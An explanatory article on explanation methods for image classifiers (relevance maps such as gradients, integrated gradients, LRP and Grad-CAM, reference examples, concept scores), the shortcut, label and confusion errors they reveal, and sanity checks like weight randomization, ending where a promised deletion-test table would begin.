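# Relevance, example and concept explanations of image classifiers, and the errors each reveals

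## What is being checked, and three ways to explain a classifier

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph with a species of bird, or a tissue slide as "healthy" or "cancer". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks that learned their task from labelled examples, so there is no written rule to inspect. A network can get the right answers by relying on something unrelated to the task, such as the colour of the background, and nobody may notice until the background changes. Explanation methods are used to find out what a trained classifier depends on. The three main kinds for images are maps of the pixels that mattered, reference images that the model represents as similar to the input, and scores for concepts that people can name.

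### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. In a convolutional network, the long-established design for image classifiers, the first layer slides small filters over the grid. Each filter produces a high value where the pixels match its learned pattern, such as an edge or a patch of a single colour. The values from one filter form a feature map, a grid that records where in the image the filter responds. Later layers slide new filters over the feature maps of earlier ones and respond to larger arrangements, such as a beak or a wheel. The grids mostly get coarser from layer to layer, so a single cell in the last layer can represent a large part of the image.

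Many networks then average each of the last feature maps over all its cells, which leaves one number per feature. The list of these numbers is the embedding, the network's representation of the whole image just before classification. In the chest X-ray classifier that Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) examined in *Mask of Truth*, the embedding has 1,024 numbers. Because of the averaging, the embedding records how much of each feature the image contains but not where the feature appears.

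From the embedding the network computes a class score (also called a logit) for every class, as a weighted sum:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\bar{A}_k$$

Here $\bar{A}_k$ is the average of feature map $k$, $w_{c,k}$ is the weight of that feature for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant for the class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. A final softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into patches and mix information between them, but they also end in an embedding and a layer of weights like this one.

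### A crow that comes out as a gull

In a toy example, a photograph shows a crow against a blue sky, and the classifier labels it a gull. The network has only two feature maps, each with four cells. The crow fills one cell and the sky fills the other three.

| Feature map | Bird's cell | Each of the three sky cells | Average | Gull weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gull-like body" | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
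| "Blue" | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 4 |

With no constant term, the gull score is 2 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.75 = 3.2. The crow score is 1 for every picture. If these are the only two classes, the softmax gives gull a probability of about 90%. Weights like these could easily result from training on pictures in which gulls fly over the sea and crows stand in fields.

Named feature maps make the toy case easier to explain than a real network, whose features have no names. Much of the work of explaining a real network is finding out what its features respond to.

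### Why a high test score does not settle the matter

"Blue" in the toy network is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Shortcuts are also called spurious correlations or Clever Hans features, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up unrelated signals. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training images, so the network can learn any feature that reduces those errors. A shortcut can even keep the network from learning better features. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that once a shortcut lets the network fit most examples confidently, those examples produce little further error signal to push it towards the features that matter. The network then overfits to the few examples where the shortcut fails.

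Testing can miss the shortcut because the test images usually contain it too. Developers hold back part of one collection for testing, so a link between label and background in the training images also appears in the test images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) measured the effect on tissue images from two hospitals whose slides differ in tint, one pinker and one more purple. For training and validation, it used 1,000 images chosen so that tint and diagnosis agreed in 98% of cases. The resulting network scored 99.0% on the validation images, where a rule that used the tint alone would already get 98%. On a test set with every combination of tint and diagnosis in equal number, the network scored 55.3% overall and 9.2% in the worst of the four groups.

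That correlation was extreme by design. On a collection of ovarian follicle images that Delzer and Bender did not alter, where follicle size is the shortcut, accuracy fell much less, from 89.3% on validation images to 84.5% on test images. But these averages conceal a failure in the worst group, where accuracy was 48.1%, no better than chance on a two-way task.

The same trade-off appears when an experimenter gradually strengthens the shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted small pictures of clothing onto unrelated photographs and added cues that matched the correct class at a chosen rate. As they raised that rate, accuracy rose on test images with the same cues and fell on test images with random cues. Testing only on images with the same cues would have suggested that the classifier was improving.

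Medical images provide less artificial warnings. Sourget and colleagues trained classifiers on chest X-rays after blanking out a box around the lungs. For pneumonia, these classifiers reached an AUC of 0.74. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. A baseline given only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view reached 0.60. Some legitimate evidence can remain outside the box, and for certain conditions it surely does. But classifiers trained on whole images also did better on images without lungs than on images showing only the lungs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they rely on the lungs.

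Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes how researchers trained networks to "predict" from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks relied on cues such as the X-ray equipment and the clinic. When the researchers blocked one cue, the networks learned another.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether two classifiers rely on the same features. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) compared two classifiers that both detected glasses in pictures well, and found that they relied on different features and shortcuts.

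### The errors to look for

Five kinds of fault account for most of what a checker will meet, and they call for different remedies.

A localized shortcut appears in one place in the image. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the condition. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists this as a documented case. Such a classifier would perform worst on patients who haven't been treated yet. Watermarks are also localized shortcuts, including the copyright tag that a well-known horse classifier relied on.

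A non-localized shortcut spreads over much or all of the image, like the tint of the hospital slides. Some are invisible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed the training photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, so that each class tended to have its own JPEG settings. The stronger the link between class and settings, the better the network did on test images compressed by the same scheme and the worse it did on the original ones, though a person would struggle to see the difference between the images. Backgrounds are an in-between case because they cover much of the picture but, unlike a tint, can be cut away from the object, which matters for finding and removing them.

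A classifier can confuse look-alike classes without using a shortcut. For example, non-experts can barely tell the sidewinder from the Saharan horned viper, and *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) found one of these snakes labelled as the other in ImageNet. A classifier that mixes them up may well be looking at the snake, which is the right part of the image, but lack features fine enough to separate the two. Such confusion is often the main problem in weak classifiers. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* describes a classifier of many dog breeds whose mistakes came mostly from confusion and underfitting, so searching for shortcuts revealed little.

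A network learns errors directly from mislabelled or contaminated training images. ImageNet has a class "tiger cat", meaning a striped domestic cat. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) ran a second model over the training images in this class, and it classified 23.8% of them as "tiger". This figure is a model's estimate rather than a hand count, but it is probably close, because the same model's answer matched the label for 99.2% of the images in the "tiger" class. A classifier that calls a tiger a "tiger cat" is reproducing the errors in its training labels.

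The last kind is an input unlike anything in the training data. A bird classifier given a chest X-ray will label it as a bird, because one of the class scores is always the highest. Delzer and Bender call the behaviour of deep networks on such inputs highly unpredictable. Milder cases occur in ordinary test sets. Volkov and colleagues found that 3.8% of ImageNet's validation images contain no object from any of its 1,000 classes.

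It is worth checking that the prediction is wrong before looking for any of these. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) collected the ImageNet validation images that all 66 classifiers in its study got wrong. Of these images, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier could identify. Unlike a wrong training label, a wrong test label does not harm the classifier, but it can lead a checker to try to explain a mistake the classifier did not make.

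### Three questions, three kinds of explanation

The kinds of explanation answer different questions. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) lists them together as ways to audit a vision model, and the crow photograph shows why someone would want to use more than one.

A relevance map, also known as a saliency, attribution or heat map, shows where the evidence for a class was by giving each pixel or region a share of the class score. For the crow, it should show whether the gull score came from the bird or the sky. It doesn't show which property of the sky affected the score, because blueness, brightness and smoothness all occupy the same pixels. Delzer and Bender point out that overlapping properties, such as a background texture and a colour cast, are hard to tell apart on a map.

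A reference example is a stored image whose embedding is close to the input's, so it shows what the model treats as similar. If the crow's neighbours are gulls, kites and aeroplanes, all against blue sky, this strongly suggests that the embedding mostly records the sky. Some methods instead compare each input with prototypes, which are typical images or image parts that represent a class. Similarity is different from training influence, an estimate of how much a prediction would change if a given training image were absent or had more weight. The stored image most similar to the input may not be the one that most influenced the prediction.

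Concept explanations address the remaining question of which concept affected the score. A concept is a property that a person can name, such as stripes, a hospital tag or a blue background. A concept vector is a direction in the network's internal representation that stands for the concept, or that the checker takes to stand for it. The checker can use the vector to test whether more "blue" raises the gull score, but somebody has to think of blue or recognise it in a method's output.

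### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can look right and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person. The distinction goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg in 2020, and *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) treats it as a foundation of the field.

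A relevance map that highlighted the crow would look sensible but be unfaithful, since most of the gull score comes from "blue". The useful map would highlight the empty sky, even though it would look broken. In experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues, where a network relied on a coloured patch in the corner, a map that highlighted the patch could score high on faithfulness. A checker who discards odd-looking maps as failures of the method will also discard evidence of a shortcut.

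It is also easy to make relevance maps more plausible without changing the classifier's behaviour much. When Dembinsky and colleagues trained networks to keep their relevance on the object, the share of relevance that fell there rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, while accuracy on test images with random cues improved by at most 1.6 points.

So an explanation needs a test that it could fail, and a reader's approval is not such a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also requires this and, following Jacovi and Goldberg, treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. A map can get the main region right and the details wrong, so a check should grade how faithful it is.

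Plausibility ratings are still useful if it is clear what they rate. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) used a language model to judge whether the concepts behind several classifiers' decisions were relevant to the task. Many explanations were rated only partly plausible, which the paper takes as a sign that the classifiers mix relevant concepts with spurious ones. That inference is sound only to the extent that the explanations are faithful; otherwise, the spurious concepts may come from the explanation method rather than the classifiers.

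## How to compute a relevance map

A relevance map normally divides the class score, not the softmax probability, among the parts of an image. A class's probability can rise just because the scores of the other classes fall, which is the reason *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives for using the score when generating images to maximise one class. The user also chooses which class to explain. Most people choose the predicted class, but after a wrong prediction it is worth making a second map for the correct class, to see whether the network found any evidence for it.

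Some methods divide the score among the pixels by tracing the calculation backwards. Others do it by covering parts of the image and recording how the score changes.

### The plain gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the class score changes when one pixel value changes slightly. For an image $x_0$ it gives the map

$$g = \left.\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max_{\text{colour}} \left|g_{ij,\text{colour}}\right|$$

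Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, where the weight on each pixel measures its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it near the image $x_0$, and the gradient gives the weights of that function. Each pixel has three gradients, one per colour, and the map uses the largest absolute value. One backward pass through the network computes all the gradients, and the map has the full resolution of the image. The main choices left to the user are how to combine the colours and whether to keep the sign.

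However, a gradient measures sensitivity, which differs from contribution. In the crow photograph, the gull score weights the average of the four "blue" cells by 4, so adding one unit of blue to any cell raises the score by 1. The gradient on the "blue" feature map is therefore 1 everywhere, even in the bird's cell, which contains no blue. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value in that cell shows where the blue is. Each sky cell then gets 1 × 1 = 1, and the bird's cell gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from "gull-like body". These sum to the gull score of 3.2. The same multiplication on pixel values is called gradient × input.

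Both versions fail when the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no relevance even though it is the only input. A deep network's score can level off in the same way, and a very strong cue may then get less relevance than a weak one.

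Gradients in deep networks are also noisy from pixel to pixel. SmoothGrad, a popular variant, averages the gradients over several copies of the image, each with different random noise added. The user has to pick the amount of noise and the number of copies.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with the flat region by averaging the gradient along a path instead of taking it at one point. The path is a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, to the input $x$:

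$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output.

This always works out, because of the chain rule. As $\alpha$ increases, the score changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial s_c/\partial x_i$. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

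$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = s_c(x) - s_c(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, and they found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. For each map, they recommend comparing the total with the change in the score and adding steps if the two disagree. This check takes little computation and is worth doing, but it only catches numerical error, so a map with a badly chosen baseline will still pass.

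The choice of baseline strongly affects the map, because the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever the image matches the baseline. With a black baseline, a crow's black feathers get almost no relevance *whatever the network does with them*, which makes it hard to tell whether the bird or the sky produced the gull score. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) addressed the same problem in a related method by using each image's mean colour as the baseline instead of black. But the mean colour of the crow photograph is close to sky blue, so with that baseline the sky gets little relevance.

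No single colour is neutral for every picture, so a variant called expected gradients averages over many baselines taken from real images. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used 50 randomly chosen X-rays as baselines and 100 samples for each map. A simpler precaution is to make the map twice with contrasting baselines and distrust any parts that change.

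Any path from baseline to input would satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal relevance to two inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values. This is a good argument for choosing it over another path, but it doesn't establish that the resulting map is faithful in any particular network.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

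Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, needs no path. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the class score at the top of the network and hand it down one layer at a time. Each unit divides the relevance it holds among the units that fed into it, and the total should stay the same throughout:

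$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = s_c$$

The natural way to divide is in proportion to what each unit contributed. If unit $i$ has the value $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ik}$ to unit $k$, it contributed $a_i w_{ik}$ out of a total $z_k = \sum_h a_h w_{hk}$. For any $k$ these fractions sum to one, so the relevance is conserved. The trouble comes when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Then $z_k$ is close to zero and the fractions become enormous. The epsilon rule prevents this by enlarging the denominator slightly:

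$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k^{(l+1)}$$

Adding $\varepsilon$ makes some relevance disappear at each unit. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a unit with $z_k = 4$ passes on 80% of its relevance, while one with $z_k = 0.25$ passes on only 20%. A larger $\varepsilon$ therefore suppresses units whose inputs almost cancelled. This makes the map cleaner, but its total falls further short of the score. The constants added in each layer can also absorb relevance.

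In the toy network, the rule (with $\varepsilon$ close to zero) first divides the gull score of 3.2 into 3.0 for "blue" and 0.2 for "gull-like body". It then shares these among the cells, giving 1 to each sky cell and 0.2 to the bird's cell, as with gradient × value. In a deeper network, a cell or pixel can also have negative relevance, meaning evidence against the class. Many displays colour positive relevance red and negative relevance blue.

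The user mainly chooses which rule to apply in each layer. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the classification layer, and a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately in the convolutional layers. Another option, the gamma rule, replaces each positive weight $w$ with $(1+\gamma)w$ before dividing the relevance. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) set $\gamma$ to 0.25 and note that higher values reduce noise but favour positive evidence.

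Conservation doesn't determine which of these is right. Bach and colleagues show this with a deliberately poor rule that divides the score according to the absolute size of each contribution. The rule conserves relevance, but it gives every input the same sign as the score, so no input can count as evidence against the class. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that two networks with identical outputs for every image can get different LRP maps, because the rules operate on the networks' internal parts. This would matter more to someone comparing two networks than to someone checking one.

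LRP takes one forward and one backward pass to compute a relevance value for every pixel. Setting it up is harder than running it, because every type of layer needs a rule.

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

A class activation map works on the last feature maps instead of the pixels. In a network that averages its feature maps before the final weighted sum, the map uses the same weights before the averaging, in each cell $u$ separately:

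$$M_c(u) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,A_k(u)$$

For the crow photograph and the class "gull", each of the three sky cells gets 4 × 1 = 4 and the bird's cell gets 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the sky supplies 12 of the total 12.8, or 94%. The map shows a bright sky around a dim bird, which reveals the shortcut. The map for the class "crow" is blank. The crow score is 1 for every picture, so it must come entirely from the constant term, and the network has no feature that counts towards a crow.

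The total of 12.8 is four times the gull score. That is no accident. Suppose the feature maps have $N$ cells. Summing the map over all of them and swapping the order of the two sums gives

$$\sum_u M_c(u) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\sum_u A_k(u) = N\sum_k w_{c,k}\,\bar{A}_k = N\,(s_c - b_c)$$

The second step holds because the average $\bar{A}_k$ is the sum over cells divided by $N$. The last step subtracts the constant from both sides of the class score's definition. So the class activation map, summed over all cells, equals the number of cells times the difference between the class score and its constant.

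Chapagai and colleagues conclude that the map is a spatial rearrangement of the evidence in the score, rather than an independent measurement of the decision. A strong map can't corroborate a strong prediction, because the same weights and feature values produce both. If the network is confidently wrong, the map will be just as strong. The map does add location, which the averaging step discarded. It leaves out the constant $b_c$, so if a class's score comes mainly from that constant, the map accounts for little of the score.

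Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with other kinds of final layers. It gets the weight of each feature map from gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k(u)}, \qquad L_c(u) = \max\!\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k(u)\Big)$$

In a network with an averaging step, the derivative is $w_{c,k}/N$ in every cell, so Grad-CAM is the class activation map divided by $N$, with negative values set to zero. Chapagai and colleagues computed both maps on eight chest X-rays and found that, after allowing for the factor $N$, they differed by at most 0.0000153, against a peak value of 31.25. Setting the negative values to zero breaks the identity for the total, so anyone checking the sum should keep them.

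When there are further layers between the feature maps and the score, they may treat cells differently, but Grad-CAM still gives each feature map a single weight. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau show in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* that Grad-CAM can then highlight regions that have no influence on the score. This error can't arise with an averaging step, because each map's weight is the same in every cell.

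These maps are coarse. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares networks, several of which reduce an image 224 pixels wide to a grid of 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. A small hospital tag may occupy a fraction of one cell. Software then enlarges the grid to fit the photograph and smooths it, which can suggest detail that the grid doesn't have. The user can choose an earlier layer for a finer grid, but its features are simpler and further from the decision.

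The maps also take little compute. For a network with an averaging step, one forward pass gives the maps for every class, which is how Chapagai and colleagues got maps for all 14 of their chest findings.

### Masking methods

Masking methods need only the network's inputs and outputs. The simplest, occlusion, slides a grey patch across the image and records how far the score drops at each position. RISE applies many random masks to the image and averages them, giving more weight to those that left the score high.

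LIME first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour. It makes many copies of the image with random superpixels covered and fits a linear model to the scores:

$$s_c \approx \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_j$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible and 0 if it isn't. The coefficient $\beta_j$ becomes the relevance of that superpixel.

SHAP takes its formula from the Shapley value, a method in economics for dividing a shared cost. Let $v(S)$ be the class score when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible, and let $n$ be the number of regions. The relevance of region $j$ is the change in the score when it becomes visible, averaged over every order in which the regions could appear:

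$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

SHAP values add up to the difference between the score of the full image and the score with everything covered, so SHAP has the completeness property too.

Suppose a grey patch activates neither feature in the toy network. Covering one sky cell then lowers the gull score by 1, and covering the bird's cell lowers it by 0.2. The score is a sum over cells, so the order of covering makes no difference and the Shapley values are again 1, 1, 1 and 0.2. All the methods that measure contributions agree here, but they differ when inputs interact. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is smaller all along the path, while the Shapley value gives each input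 half. They call preferring one method over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right, and it means that two maps can differ without either being wrong.

The fill that replaces a covered region has the same effect as a baseline. If the fill is sky blue, covering the sky changes nothing, so the three sky cells get zero. Covering the bird turns its cell blue and *raises* the gull score from 3.2 to 4.0, so the bird gets −0.8. This map doesn't highlight the sky, though the bird's negative value is strange enough to make a careful checker suspicious. A picture with holes also looks unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone.

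Computing exact Shapley values for pixels is infeasible. A 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a single ordering of them would take 10,000 runs of the network. Software therefore groups pixels into regions, samples orderings or uses a different estimator. Chapagai and colleagues made their SHAP maps with expected gradients, which doesn't mask any pixels, so it helps to check what a program labelled "SHAP" computes. For LIME, they used 1,000 masked copies per map and filled the masked superpixels with zeros. Because both methods take so much computation, they ran them on at most 500 X-rays per hospital, but they ran Grad-CAM on every decision.

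Nishankar and colleagues benchmarked the running times of 13 methods on 1,000 images and eight networks, using one graphics processor.

| Method | Main choices | Average time per map | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | How to combine colours | 32 ms | Pixel |
| SmoothGrad | Amount of noise, number of copies | 21 ms | Pixel |
| Integrated gradients | Baseline, number of steps | 480 ms | Pixel |
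| LRP for transformers (one network only) | Rule for each layer | 57 ms | Pixel |
| Grad-CAM | Layer | 27 ms | Cell of the feature map |
| RISE | Number and size of masks | 670 ms | Blurred region |
| LIME | Superpixels, fill, number of copies | 1.5 s | Superpixel |
| Occlusion | Patch size, step, fill | 11 s | Patch |

Small differences in speed among the fast methods mean little. SmoothGrad repeats the plain gradient several times and still ran faster, which suggests that something other than the calculation took up much of the time. The large differences matter because, at these speeds, maps for 10,000 images would take under five minutes with Grad-CAM and about 31 hours with occlusion.

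### What changes for vision transformers

A vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token with a weighted average of information from the others, and the network computes those weights from the image. The original design adds a class token that collects information from the patches, and computes the class score from this token alone.

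This affects Grad-CAM because the patch tokens no longer influence the score after the last layer, so their gradients there are zero. The user has to take the tokens from just before the last attention step, as Chapagai and colleagues did. Their images were 320 pixels wide with patches of 16 pixels, which gives a 20 × 20 grid, finer than the 10 × 10 grid of their convolutional network. But the identity for the sum no longer holds, because the score isn't an average over these tokens. Many later transformers have no class token, and the identity holds again for those that average their final grid and apply a linear layer.

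Grad-CAM can fail even on a network with a final grid. One version of EfficientViT uses a kind of attention that needs less computation. In a benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the peak of its Grad-CAM map fell inside the box around the object in 55% of images, while a random point would fall there in 61%. *HiLRP*, also by Nishankar and colleagues, attributes this to the lack of a final spatial grid, but a check reported in the benchmark paper found a 7 × 7 grid whose values were much more uniform than in another transformer. Uniformity is the more convincing explanation because it rests on a direct measurement.

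It is tempting to use the attention weights themselves as the map. Attention rollout does this by multiplying the weights through the layers:

$$R_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I)\,R_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

$A_l$ is the table of attention weights in layer $l$, and the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the part of each token that bypasses attention. The row for the class token becomes the map. The formula doesn't depend on which class is being explained, so the maps for "gull" and "crow" are the same. The map shows which patches could have contributed to the decision, but not whether they counted for or against it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier findings that quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction. Rollout also needs a class token, which only one of the seven transformers in the benchmark had.

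Several methods add gradients to make attention maps specific to a class. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) argues that these methods often use the gradients only to reweight parts of the attention or as an auxiliary score, without changing how relevance passes from token to token.

LRP can follow the class score through a transformer, but it needs new rules, and a missing rule does damage that nobody would notice. The culprit is normalisation, a step that rescales each token by its own spread. Leaving aside a tiny stabilising term, doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, so $f(ta) = f(a)$ for every positive $t$. Differentiating with respect to $t$ at $t = 1$ gives

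$$\sum_j a_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = 0$$

Gradient × input relevance therefore sums to exactly zero across a normalisation step. Treating the divisor as a constant during the backward pass fixes this. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues show what happens without such a fix by applying an existing transformer version of LRP to five newer networks with no rules for their special layers. The relevance summed to zero on four networks and to about three times the class score on the fifth, yet the maps still looked well placed on the objects.

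Attention needs its own rule because it multiplies attention weights by token values, and both depend on the image. AttnLRP, the existing version, splits the relevance between the two. In the *HiLRP* tests, it retained 0.29 of the total relevance, whereas holding the attention weights constant and sending all the relevance through the values retained 0.82. But the split version located objects better on the standard transformer. Holding the weights constant also means that a cue receives no relevance for directing attention elsewhere.

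*HiLRP* itself preserves the total only approximately. At the pixels, the sum ranged from 13% to 77% of the class score on those five networks, so users should record that percentage with every map. Networks that replace attention with yet another mechanism need further rules, and *MambaLIFT* (2026) develops some for one of them, VMamba.

### A blue tint over the whole photograph

In the original crow photograph, the shortcut and the bird occupy different cells. Suppose a camera fault tints the whole picture blue, so "blue" is 1 in all four cells and "gull-like body" is unchanged. The gull score rises to 2 × 0.1 + 4 × 1 = 4.2.

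| Photograph | Map in each sky cell | Map in the bird's cell | Sum | Gull score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| Tinted blue | 4 | 4.8 | 16.8 | 4.2 |

The class activation map now peaks on the bird, even though the bird's body still supplies only 0.2 of the 4.2. Blue supplies the other 4.0, a slightly larger share than before.

Display settings can make this much worse. Programs often rescale a map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, as Nishankar and colleagues did throughout their benchmark. The sky is then 0 and the bird is 1, so the picture shows a bright bird on an empty background, which is what a checker hopes to see from a good classifier.

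Switching methods doesn't help, because gradient × value on the feature maps, LRP and masking with grey patches all give 1, 1, 1 and 1.2. The maps are correct in that the bird's cell holds the most evidence for "gull". But each method adds up all the evidence in a cell, so the 4.0 from blue and the 0.8 from the body become a single 4.8. The map therefore shows where the evidence is, but not which property of that place provides it. Separating the two contributions requires keeping the features apart, which is easy here only because the features have names.

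## Checking that relevance maps reflect the model, and comparing them across many images

The crow's map is small enough to check by hand, with two features and four cells, but a real network's map is not. Every method produces a map, whether or not that map reflects what the network learned. Some simple tests catch the worst failures. Randomizing the network's weights is a sensible first test because it can rule out a whole method before anyone studies individual images. The next tests are deleting the highlighted pixels and comparing the map with the output of an edge detector.

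### Randomizing the weights

A network's weights hold everything it learned in training, so a map that explains the network should change when random numbers replace them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They made a map with the trained network, then randomised the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and made a new map of the same image at each stage.

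The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when parts of the network were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however much of the network was random. Such a method is useless for finding shortcuts, because a network that had learned nothing would produce nearly the same map. Newer methods can fail too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reset the last three layers of VGG16, a standard convolutional network, and found a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the old and new maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP.

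For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the map values. The bird in the test photograph stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the absolute values of the maps stayed correlated with those of the original maps. With the signs kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found a similar drop for integrated gradients.

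A linear classifier shows why. Its relevance for pixel $i$ is $x_i w_i$. Take a second classifier with unrelated weights $w'_i$, and suppose both sets of weights are random with an average of zero. Across the pixels of one image,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(xw,\,xw') = \mathrm{Var}(x)\,E[w]\,E[w'] = 0$$

$$\mathrm{Cov}(|xw|,\,|xw'|) = \mathrm{Var}(|x|)\,E|w|\,E|w'| > 0$$

The two maps share the factor $|x|$, which is the image itself. If a fifth of the pixels are white (1), the rest are black (0) and the weights follow a normal distribution, the absolute maps have a correlation of 0.58 even though the classifiers have nothing in common. This test should therefore use signed maps.

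The test can also be too lenient. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that a map of pure noise passes with one of the best possible scores, because two draws of noise don't resemble each other. Noisy methods get an advantage for the same reason. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes one fix, which is to average the results over several noisy copies of the input.

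The test can also be too strict. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't use it, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are reset. Binder and colleagues saw this in VGG16 with LRP: grass and water stayed blank, while hats and the outline of a fish stayed highlighted. In networks with skip connections, which copy values past a layer, resetting one layer may barely change the class scores, in which case the map shouldn't change much either. It is safer to reset every layer and confirm that the predictions have changed.

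The result of a sanity check also depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these images, so its failure on ordinary photographs may be partly due to the photographs.

For these reasons the randomization test is better at rejecting methods than at ranking them. Guided backpropagation did worse on it than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. But when Binder and colleagues covered image regions and measured how the class probability changed, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed all three.

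A slower version shuffles the training labels instead of altering the weights directly. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels, then compared their maps with those of normal networks. On a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. This version requires a full training run, so few people will want to repeat it for every classifier.

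### Deleting the highlighted pixels

A method that passes can still give a wrong map of a particular image. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least relevant and records the class score or probability after each step. If the map is right, the score falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test adds pixels back to an empty or blurred image in the same order, and a large area under the curve indicates a good map.

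The correct relevance map for the crow photograph ranks the sky first. The table shows the gull score after each deletion, for two ways of filling the deleted cells.

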